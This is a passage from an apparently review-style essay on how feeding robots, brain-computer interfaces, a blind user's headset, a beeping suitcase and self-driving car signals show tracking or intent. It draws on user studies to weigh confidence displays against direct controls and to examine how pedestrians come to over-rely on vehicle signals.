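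Before each bite reaches the user, the arm moves to a position from which its camera can see the face. The user can then tell the arm to continue, or choose a setting that lets it continue by itself once it detects a face at about the expected distance. While the arm moves, the app shows the percentage of the movement completed, and a lock symbol means that the arm will stay still until the user presses a button. These features show what the robot is doing rather than how well it is sensing. The exception is a settings screen where users can change the arm's position and see how well face detection works from there. The paper does not describe a numerical measure of the robot's confidence that it has found the face.

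The robot does calculate confidence for something else, which is whether there is food on the fork. If the user has turned on automatic progress, the robot acts on this confidence without displaying it:

- *0.75 or above for three seconds.* The robot assumes that it has picked up the food and moves on to the face.
- *0.25 or below for three seconds.* The robot assumes that it has missed and goes back to the plate.
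- *Anything else.* The robot waits for the user to decide.

This rule works like an adaptive cue because it prompts the user only when the robot's confidence is low. A similar rule for face detection could accept clear views and prompt the user about doubtful ones, but like other adaptive cues, it would fail when the robot's confidence was high and its detection was wrong. Nanavati and colleagues note that a bent fork or a shifted camera easily disrupts the food detector.

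### Finding a face in changing light

In the first of two studies by Nanavati and colleagues, five people with motor impairments and one of the community researchers each ate a meal of their choice in an office, conference room or cafeteria. The robot rarely had trouble reaching their mouths. For five of the six, it stopped where they could eat every bite, and for the sixth it did so 94% of the time. It had much more trouble picking up food, failing in 45 of 182 attempts. Even a perfect indicator of face tracking would have been little use in these meals, because it would not have shown when the robot failed to pick up food.

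In the second study, the same community researcher ate ten meals with the robot over five days at home, and face detection became a real problem. He ate in bed on some days and in his wheelchair on others. Windows, lamps and white or reflective surfaces caused backlighting, glare and shadows. He responded in three ways:

- *He adjusted the robot.* He moved the arm to a new viewing position, checked how well it detected his face from there, and repeated this until detection was reliable.
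- *He changed what the camera saw.* When he realised that reflections from his forehead were causing false detections, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head.
- *He stopped relying on face detection.* In some light it was so poor that he didn't want the arm to approach by itself, in case it came near his eyes. He steered the arm to his mouth instead.

This is the best available evidence of a disabled person using tracking information to decide when to rely on a robot. He let the robot approach when detection was good and took over when detection was bad. In six of the ten meals, the robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth on its own.

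However, he had helped to design the robot, researchers were present at every meal, and the study had no comparison condition without the information. He also used the detection view mainly to set up the arm, rather than watching an indicator light throughout dinner. Checking the view beforehand doesn't distract from eating and can reveal problems that last the whole meal, such as a badly placed lamp, but it can't reveal problems that start later, such as the sun coming out.

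He managed to eat while watching television, since he could listen to the programme while looking at the arm. He had to give up eating while working because he needed to pay attention to the robot and couldn't read at the same time. A visual tracking indicator would also have kept him from reading, but a sound might have let him look away from the arm when tracking was good.

### Questions that a confidence figure would not answer

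*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that can feed people, give them drinks and wipe their mouths. A light on the camera mount comes on when the robot needs the user's attention. Users can type or speak questions about the robot's behaviour, and a language model answers them from records that include where the robot has detected the user's head. At regular intervals, the model also describes what has changed, and this text appears when the screen isn't showing anything else.

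Two care recipients who had helped to develop FEAST used it at home for three meals each. The robot delivered 70 of 76 bites successfully. Both users rated its safety and adaptability highly but thought it could be more transparent. During the six meals, they asked the researchers 20 questions, many of which they could have asked the robot if its question page had been available throughout.

One user had programmed the robot to finish wiping his mouth when he kept his head still, but with the wiper at his mouth, he couldn't see the screen to check what the robot was waiting for. He suggested adding a small display to the gripper. A tracking indicator on a phone or tablet would be just as hard to see when the robot is closest to the face.

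He wanted to know what he was supposed to do, which a confidence figure would not have shown him. When the other user leaned forward to drink, the robot misclassified the movement as a nod, her signal that she had finished, and moved the cup away too soon. A lamp showing how well the robot could detect her head might have stayed bright, because the robot detected the movement clearly and only its interpretation was wrong. She solved the problem by switching from nods to a button.

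Another display took up too much of the same user's attention. During a meal with company, she set the robot to wait 100 seconds before starting the next bite, and the screen showed a countdown. She kept watching it while trying to follow the conversation. The countdown showed time rather than confidence, but her experience supports the complaints of caption readers and simulator drivers about displays that change continuously.

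FEAST deals with one serious tracking error, detecting the wrong person, without involving the user. Before each meal, the researchers set the region where the user's head should be. If the robot detects a head outside it, such as that of a caregiver standing behind the user, it stops and enters a safe state. This check is valuable because the robot's confidence alone would not reveal the error. The check would still not catch another person who leaned into the region, and it could stop the robot needlessly when the user leaned out.

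The written explanations are a less certain safeguard. Jenamani and colleagues warn that the language model can make mistakes in explaining the robot's behaviour as well as in changing it. Users could find a fluent but wrong account of what the robot has sensed harder to question than a dim lamp.

### Setting how readily the robot acts

A robot could also let users choose how sure it must be before it acts. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea for the timing of bites from a feeding robot. Users wear a motion sensor on glasses and a microphone against the throat, which pick up head movements, chewing and talking. Software uses each second of signals to predict how soon the user will want the next bite. The robot's arm moves forward if the predicted time is at or below a threshold, and otherwise stops.

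At the middle of five settings, the threshold is six seconds. The arm moves if the software predicts a wait of five seconds, then stops if the user starts talking and the prediction rises to eight. A more assertive setting has a higher threshold, so the arm moves even when the software predicts a longer wait.

The predictions were not very accurate, with an average error of 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. Even so, 13 of 15 participants without impairments ranked the system first overall, ahead of a robot that fed them every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to open their mouths. An inaccurate prediction may be tolerable here because the software keeps updating it and the user can pause the arm by chewing or talking.

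Those 15 people could not choose the setting, because the researchers fixed it at the middle level to avoid confusion. Only the two people who tested the system at home, both with motor impairments, chose their own. One picked the least assertive setting and the other the most assertive, and both liked the result. The first had tried no other setting, so his choice is weak evidence of a firm preference. But the contrast suggests that a single threshold chosen by a designer would not suit everyone.

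Letting users set a threshold for how sure the robot must be before it acts solves the attention problem, because the robot applies the threshold without users having to watch anything. Users can also choose the threshold according to their own values. However, a fixed threshold doesn't adjust when circumstances change, and users need to understand what they are setting. The two home users could learn this by watching the arm start and stop, so its movement served as a kind of indicator.

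That movement also changed what people did, which in turn altered the signals that controlled the robot. As the fork came close, some participants opened their mouths in anticipation, and this caused the system to stop. For the home study, Padmanabha and colleagues made the arm finish its approach once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth.

### When a display changes the signal

This kind of loop is central to how people learn to use devices that read muscle or brain activity. A prosthetic hand might match the pattern of muscle activity in the wearer's forearm to a grip, and a *brain–computer interface* converts brain activity into commands. Both are designed to track what the user intends, so a running display of how well the software is decoding the signal is a tracking indicator. It is also a training aid, because the user can try different ways of tensing a muscle or imagining a movement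 and see which the software recognises best.

Better results with such a display don't necessarily mean better reliance. Suppose a prosthesis decodes 80 of 100 intended grips correctly, and the wearer without a display attempts all of them, so 20 fail. A display might help in either of two ways:

| Effect of the display | Grips decoded correctly | Grips attempted | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
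| None | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Trains the wearer's signal | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Improves reliance | 80 | 90, leaving out 10 that would have failed | 10 |

The display halves the number of failures in both cases, but the wearer knows when to hold back only in the last row. An experimenter who counted only dropped cups could not distinguish the two cases without also knowing how the abandoned attempts would have gone, as with refused bites. Removing the display after some practice would also help distinguish them, because a trained muscle signal should last for a while, but the wearer would immediately lose information about the current grip.

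The device's own movement can show users how well it is tracking them. In Ramos-Murguialday, Schürholz and colleagues (2012), *Proprioceptive Feedback and Brain Computer Interface (BCI) Based Neuroprostheses*, 24 healthy people wore a robotic frame that could bend and straighten their fingers. In one task they imagined moving the hand without any feedback, and in another the frame moved their fingers as live feedback. Feeling the fingers move requires no visual attention. But because the feeling comes only once the device has acted, it can help users produce a better signal next time, not decide whether to allow the current movement.

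### Falsely good and falsely bad feedback

Experimenters can falsify a display to separate what it tells people from how well the decoding is working. Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup (2010) did this in *Biased feedback in brain-computer interfaces* with 11 healthy people, ten of whom had never used a brain-computer interface. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity while they imagined moving their left or right hand. Imagining a movement typically weakens certain brain rhythms on the opposite side of the head, and software used this to judge which hand the person was imagining moving.

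On each four-second trial, a ball fell down a screen, and participants tried to steer it into a basket on the left or right. Normally the ball's sideways position would reflect the software's estimate of which hand the person was imagining moving. The experimenters pushed the ball towards the correct basket on some trials and towards the wrong one on others, by a small or large amount. Only a fifth of the trials had unbiased feedback, and participants did not know about the bias until the end. The researchers calculated accuracy from the software's actual output rather than the biased display, which shows how the false feedback affected the brain signals.

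| Feedback | Accuracy in all sessions | Accuracy in sessions with weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Much too good | 68.1% | 61.8% |
| Slightly too good | 67.4% | 59.9% |
| Unbiased | 68.2% | 54.4% |
| Slightly too bad | 67.9% | 56.9% |
| Much too bad | 66.8% | 59.0% |

Falsifying the feedback made almost no difference on average. But people who controlled the ball well with accurate feedback tended to do worse with false feedback, while those who performed near chance tended to do better. Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup suggest that skilled users need accurate feedback to adjust their signals, whereas beginners may see an accurate display as random and lose motivation.

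Some of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. Each session had only 36 trials for each kind of feedback, so luck alone would typically shift a score by about 8 percentage points. In many sessions with a low score with unbiased feedback, the person will have been unlucky on those trials. Their scores with other feedback would then look better even if the feedback had no effect, and the opposite would happen in sessions with a high unbiased score. Falsely bad feedback also seemed to help the weak group, which is suspicious because it should hardly have encouraged them. The researchers tested the overall pattern by reshuffling their data, which may partly correct for this problem, but their separate analysis of the weak sessions does not.

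A later experiment in which people controlled a human-like robot gives some support to the idea that encouragement helps learning. In *Effect of biased feedback on motor imagery learning in BCI-teleoperation system* (2014), falsely good or bad feedback did not significantly change how well people controlled the robot at the time, and their average control stayed at chance level. But their skill at imagining the movements, measured offline, improved about twice as much with falsely good feedback as with raw feedback. This result comes from 13 people, after the researchers excluded three with unusual scores.

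Inaccurate feedback might also affect rehabilitation, which aims to change the brain rather than control a device. Jeong, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the cortical effect of false positive feedback on motor learning* that many researchers consider reducing false positive feedback crucial in this training, although no one had yet tested how such feedback affects the brain's ability to change.

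These experiments did not measure reliance. The ball fell whether or not participants wanted to go ahead, so they could not hold back a command when the display looked bad. The experiments also used brain signals. Muscle signals are usually easier to produce, so people who control a prosthesis with their muscles may need less encouragement.

The results suggest that training and reliance can require different displays. A display that overstates performance might keep a beginner practising, and does little harm when the user is only moving a ball on a screen. But if someone is holding a hot drink with a prosthesis, the same display would hide the weak signals that should make them put the cup down. To get both benefits, a designer could offer an encouraging display for practice and an accurate one for everyday use, and make clear to the wearer which one is on.

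### Control as an alternative to a display

Nanavati and colleagues based their feeding robot on the view that people can overcome many failures if they can stop, retry, adjust and steer the robot. On this view, developers would often do better to work on controls than on a confidence display. Controls can help even when the robot hasn't detected a problem, and users can press the same few buttons whether the robot misses their face, it drops a potato or they change their mind.

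Their results give this view considerable support. In the six campus meals, users resolved 47 problems themselves, while researchers stepped in 24 times. Nearly half of the 47 came from one meal, in which pop-ups kept covering the app. Once, the robot stopped too far from a man's mouth, probably because it had registered an obstacle that wasn't there. He pressed "retry" and the robot moved the rest of the way. He didn't need to know the cause, and an indicator of face tracking would not have shown it.

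At home, the community researcher could need many movements to steer the arm to his mouth manually, which was tiring, so he adjusted its resting position until turning a single joint brought the fork to him. He could then bypass face detection by pressing one button. He said that having control kept him from getting frustrated when the robot failed.

But users also need to know when to take control. He could judge when to bypass face detection partly because he could see how badly it was working. Otherwise, he might not have known there was a problem until the fork approached his eyes. The robot's top speed near the face was 12 centimetres a second in most of the campus meals, so the fork would take at least 2.5 seconds to cover the last 30 centimetres. That may be enough time to tap a phone, but one participant controlled his phone by voice, which he couldn't do while he was chewing or while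 anyone was talking. Users could also press an emergency stop button, but researchers then had to restart the software.

Information can also help people decide when to give control back to the robot. If someone is steering the arm by hand because glare has disrupted face detection, and nothing shows that detection has recovered once the sun goes in, they may keep doing tiring work that the robot could do well.

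A display therefore adds more to good controls when people can't notice a failure in time without it. An eater can see that the fork is empty and needs only a way to send it back. But if the software mistakes a bright patch on their forehead for a face, they can't tell without a display until the arm moves, which may be too late for someone with slow controls to stop it.

An experiment could test this by varying the display and the controls separately. Users would eat some meals with a tracking indicator and some without, and in each case they would have either only a stop button or the full set of controls. If control is what matters, people with the full controls should handle poor tracking about equally well with and without the indicator. If they also need to know when to use those controls, the indicator should still help them, especially those who need several seconds to press a button.

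## Studies of people who are tracked but do not operate the system

A grandchild who leans into a feeding robot's view isn't being fed and has no controls, so the child can only stay put, move away or say something. A lamp that dims as tracking gets worse helps little with that choice, because the child needs to know whether the robot has detected them and what it will do next. Bystanders also rarely get instructions or practice, so an indicator has to make sense to people seeing it for the first time.

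A machine moving through a crowd can't warn someone it has failed to detect. A feeding robot can dim its lamp when it doesn't detect a face, because a face should be in front of it. In a crowd, the undetected person's only clue is the absence of a signal, and a machine that has no signal, or has it switched off, looks the same.

### A light on a blind child's headset

Project Tokyo, the Microsoft research project behind the PeopleLens, added a strip of lights to the top of its headset for the people around the wearer. *A Dynamic AI System for Extending the Capabilities of Blind People* (Grayson, Thieme and colleagues, 2020) describes a white light that moves along the strip to follow the nearest person the system has detected, and flashes green when the system identifies that person to the wearer. Suppose Maya wants to talk to the wearer and sees the white light off to one side. She moves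 until it is in the middle and flashes green, and she then knows that the wearer has just heard a name from her direction.

Morrison and colleagues added the strip because they saw that people shifted their bodies to help the headset identify them but couldn't tell whether it had worked. They chose light because the 12-year-old they were working with felt awkward about others hearing the headset's sounds. The first version showed a light for everyone in view, but people couldn't tell which light was theirs, so the team kept only the light for the nearest person.

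The boy wore the final version in two drama classes. The team saw children and adults use the light to help the headset detect them, and occasionally to avoid detection, so at least some of them understood the light well enough to act on it. But the researchers did not record video or audio of these classes and relied on notes and the headset's data. They don't report how often people responded to the light, or whether the headset then recognised them sooner. They also didn't hold a class with the light off for comparison.

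The team did measure the accuracy of the underlying software, frame by frame, on 14 minutes of video of 18 children. When the software detected a person, it was right 97% of the time, though it missed about one person in five. When it named someone, the name was right only 22% of the time. The finished headset did better because it combined information across frames, but the team could not easily measure by how much. The white light was therefore probably much more dependable than the green flash. The flash looks the same whether the wearer has heard the right name or the wrong one, but Maya could clear up a mistake by saying hello, so these mistakes did little harm.

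Thieme, Cutrell and colleagues (2020) explain in *Interpretability as a Dynamic of Human-AI Interaction* that bystanders can also use the light to test the system and to evade it if they don't want to be captured. They suggest that this openness can ease concerns about the headset, but they did not measure those concerns. Morrison argues in Microsoft's *Using AI, people who are blind are able to find familiar faces* that people who know when they are being seen also know when they are not.

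That holds only for the nearest person. Someone standing behind Maya gets no light, although the headset may be tracking them too. Removing the extra lights made the strip easier for Maya to read but less useful to anyone else who wanted to avoid the camera. The white light also appears only after the system has detected someone, so people can use it to cut the tracking short but not to prevent it.

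### A suitcase that beeps at people in the way

*BBeep* (Kayukawa, Higuchi and colleagues, 2019) presents a suitcase that helps blind travellers by beeping at pedestrians who are about to walk into them. Sound can alert pedestrians who would miss a light because they are looking at their phones. A camera on the suitcase detects people and measures their distance, and the software extends each person's recent path a few seconds into the future. The suitcase beeps slowly if someone seems likely to collide with the traveller within 5 seconds, and faster if the collision seems likely within 2.5 seconds. It also rings a bell to signal the traveller to stop if anything is within 70 cm.

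The team first left the suitcase in a corridor and recorded the paths of 399 passers-by. People gave it more room when it beeped than when it was silent, and when the beeps came 5 seconds ahead rather than 2.5. How urgent the beeps sounded made no clear difference.

Six blind people then took the suitcase through crowds at the gates of Pittsburgh's airport. Each walked about 20 metres five times: twice with the sounds coming from a speaker, twice with the same sounds played only to the traveller through headphones, and once in silence.

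| Sound | Pedestrians on a collision course, per walk | Pedestrians who came within 70 cm, per walk |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 6.67 | 0.41 |
| Headphones | 5.91 | 2.00 |
| None | 6.67 | 3.00 |

The travellers heard the same warnings with the speaker as with the headphones, so the difference between those two rows must come mostly from pedestrians hearing the warnings. Only five people came within 70 cm in all the walks with the speaker. The reasons included a pedestrian wearing headphones, a traveller who turned suddenly, and people against a wall who had no room to move away.

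Kayukawa and colleagues' study is the strongest field evidence that a signal based on tracking can change what bystanders do, though it included only six travellers. The researchers did not ask the pedestrians what they thought of the signal. Some beeps were unnecessary because the pedestrian had already noticed the traveller, and the travellers said they wouldn't use the speaker in quiet places such as libraries.

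The beeps prompt pedestrians to move but don't show how well the suitcase is tracking them. A mistaken beep makes a pedestrian take only an unnecessary step or two. Silence was also harmless, because people at the airport had never encountered the suitcase and didn't expect a warning. If such suitcases became common, people absorbed in their phones might start to rely on the beep, and would then be worse off when the camera failed to detect them.

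### Cars that signal to pedestrians

Far more experiments have tested signals from self-driving cars to pedestrians. Some of the simulator studies described earlier used displays inside the car to show passengers which pedestrians it had detected. An *external human–machine interface*, or eHMI, is a display on the outside, such as a band of light around the windscreen. *A qualitative focus groups study* distinguishes several kinds of message an eHMI could give, including intention (what the car is about to do), status (whether it is driving itself) and awareness (what it has detected), which is the closest to a tracking indicator.

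Pedestrians seem to care more about a self-driving car's intent than about what it perceives. Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, began with a display that showed whether a car was driving itself. Adding information about the car's intent brought improvements, but people regarded additional information about what it perceived as an "obvious gimmick".

*External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, a review, describes another experiment, in which a car had separate signals for detecting a pedestrian and for yielding. A light bar or a drawing of an eye showed that the car had detected the pedestrian, and a sweeping light or an animated walking figure showed that it would yield. With these displays, people started crossing sooner after the car stopped than they did with no display. But the experiment compared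 the whole display with none, so the result doesn't establish whether the detection signal contributed anything.

The wording of a message also affects how people misread it. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent* compared "I am braking" with "I intend to yield to you", using videos of an approaching car. Both messages helped people recognise when the car was going to yield, and the absence of a message drew attention to the car not yielding. However, people repeatedly misread the car's slowing down when it came with the braking message. A car can brake for many reasons, and the message doesn't specify which one applies. "I have detected you" is even less informative, since a car can detect someone without slowing down.

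### When a reliable signal fails

Pedestrians can check a car's signal against its movement, but after many correct signals they may stop doing so. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested this in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020) with 60 people who could walk across a virtual road in a room-sized simulator. A car came round a blind bend at 30 mph. On some trials it yielded, usually with a pulsing band of white light, and on others it drove on with the light off. The light came on one second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and one second after for the rest.

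The light was right the first 18 times it came on, but the 19th time, the car kept going at full speed. Thirty-five per cent of people were on the road when it passed, with no significant difference between the two groups. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) report in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?* that about 30% were hit. People almost never stepped out when a car drove on with its light off, so the light must have led most of those on the road to step out.

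Some features of the experiment probably affected that figure. The researchers told participants in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding, so people were relying on that as well as on their own experience. Nobody could get hurt. The team also excluded seven participants who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding, which partly explains why stepping out without a signal looks so rare.

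This can fairly be called overreliance, even though the signal had been right every time. A signal that fails 15% of the time would still be right 18 times in a row in about one run out of 19, so people had little evidence that failures were rare enough to trust it with their lives. They could also have easily checked whether the car was slowing down by waiting another second or two.

Average trust fell to about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 on the failed trials. It recovered almost at once when the light worked again, though people in the early-light group trusted the light a little less than before and waited longer before stepping out. When the light failed again after six more correct signals, nobody in the early-light group was on the road as the car passed, but some people in the late-light group were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait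 and check the car's movement, while the late-light group had less time to do this. If so, an earlier signal is safer only for people who use the extra time to check it against the car's movement.

A signal that works as designed can also mislead people. Lee and colleagues had 30 people cross a virtual road in front of a car that was slowing down either for them or for a red traffic light further on. The car's signal came on in both cases. Participants did 30 trials with no signal, 30 with a pulsing band of light and 30 with flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to give way. In each set, the car yielded 24 times and slowed for the traffic light six times. Nobody told the participants what the signals meant.

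The most informative crossings are those that began while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, when its intention was still unclear.

| Signal | Crossed in this range when the car was yielding | Crossed in this range when it was slowing for the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

The headlights increased crossing by more than half, both when the car was yielding and when it was not. They made people more willing to cross but no better at telling when it was safe. People could partly tell from the car's movement whether it was yielding, since they crossed about twice as often when it was, even without a signal.

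All 14 collisions happened in trials where the car was not yielding. Eleven came in the 174 trials with flashing headlights, and three came in the 348 trials with the pulsing band or no signal. Five people accounted for all the collisions, so the result is better evidence of a risk to some pedestrians than of how the average person behaves.

People became more cautious as the trials went on. They waited longer before crossing in front of a car with flashing headlights, and 13 of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three sets. But the signal misled them six times in every 30, which gave them many chances to learn. On a real road, misleading signals might be much rarer, and even one collision while learning would be unacceptable.

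### From "seen" to "safe"

A light that shows only detection is likely to make this problem worse. A pedestrian who takes the light to mean that it is safe to cross is assuming that the car has detected them and not the person beside them, will keep tracking them, will brake for them, and has room to stop. The light is evidence only that the car has detected someone.

An invented example shows how little a detection light would help pedestrians decide when to cross. Of 100 pedestrians near a road, a car detects 98, including all 40 for whom it will stop and 58 of the 60 it will drive past. Its light comes on for each pedestrian it detects. If all 98 took the light to mean that the car would stop, 58 of them (59%) would be wrong. A perfect detector would not help, because the light would then come on for all 100, including the 60 the car will drive past.

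Such a light is more useful when it stays off, because the two pedestrians without a light know that the car may not have seen them and that they should wait. Pedestrians can draw that conclusion only if they know that the car has a working light, which is hard to tell on a street where only some cars have one. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a signal may come on when a car has detected them but is yielding to someone else.

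*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they crossed a virtual street with several lanes, and found that a car's correct signal that it would stop sometimes misled them about a car in another lane. Messages addressed to the pedestrian, such as "walk", misled people more than messages about the car, such as "stopping". An instruction to walk seems to cover the whole road, while "stopping" describes one vehicle. Putting signals on the cars in both lanes reduced the errors, perhaps because people then had less reason to rely on the signal from the wrong lane. This can't help when the second car is an older model with no display.

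Being seen by a feeding robot can even be dangerous. If the camera mistakes the grandchild for the eater, a bright lamp means the fork may be heading for the child's face. The child might instead think the lamp means the robot has noticed them and will keep clear. A signal showing where the arm is about to go would help a bystander more.

How much harm a wrong light does depends on what people do in response to it. Maya risks only an awkward moment if she trusts the green flash on the headset, so the light may be worth having even if it is often wrong. A pedestrian who trusts a car's light risks being killed. The headset's light may therefore be a reasonable design for a classroom but a poor model for a vehicle or a robot arm.

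### Having no signal also leaves people guessing

Supporters of external signals can reply that people have to make a decision anyway. Pedestrians and drivers now settle who goes first partly by watching each other, and *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* points out that a car without a driver can't take part in this. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), people hesitated more and found the situation harder to understand when they met a self-driving car without a display than when they met a car with a human driver. Adding a display reduced their hesitation and made the situation easier to understand.

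This is a good argument for showing what a car will do, but a weaker one for showing only what it has detected. Hesitation can also be the safer choice. A pedestrian who waits because they can't tell what a car is doing loses a few seconds, but one who crosses because of a misleading signal may be hit. An experiment that measures only how quickly people decide would make the signal look better even when it misleads them.

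Designers can reduce how much pedestrians have to guess without inviting them to cross too soon. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* describes a display with three stages. It shows a red figure while the car is driving. When the car begins to slow for a pedestrian, an amber hand signals that the car is yielding but the person should wait. The green figure and the words "please cross" appear only once the car has stopped. A pedestrian who follows this display loses some time but doesn't have to rely on a moving car to stop.

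Instruction can also help, depending on what it covers. In *Importance of Instruction*, people found it easier to predict the car's behaviour after someone had explained its display. But Kaleefathullah's participants also knew what their light was supposed to mean, and about a third of them still walked in front of the car. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explaining an unfamiliar signal in advance led people to trust it too much. An explanation for bystanders therefore needs to include what the signal doesn't mean, such as that a car may have seen them and still not stop. That is a lot to explain to people who, unlike the owner of a feeding robot or a headset, never chose to use the machine and may see it only once.
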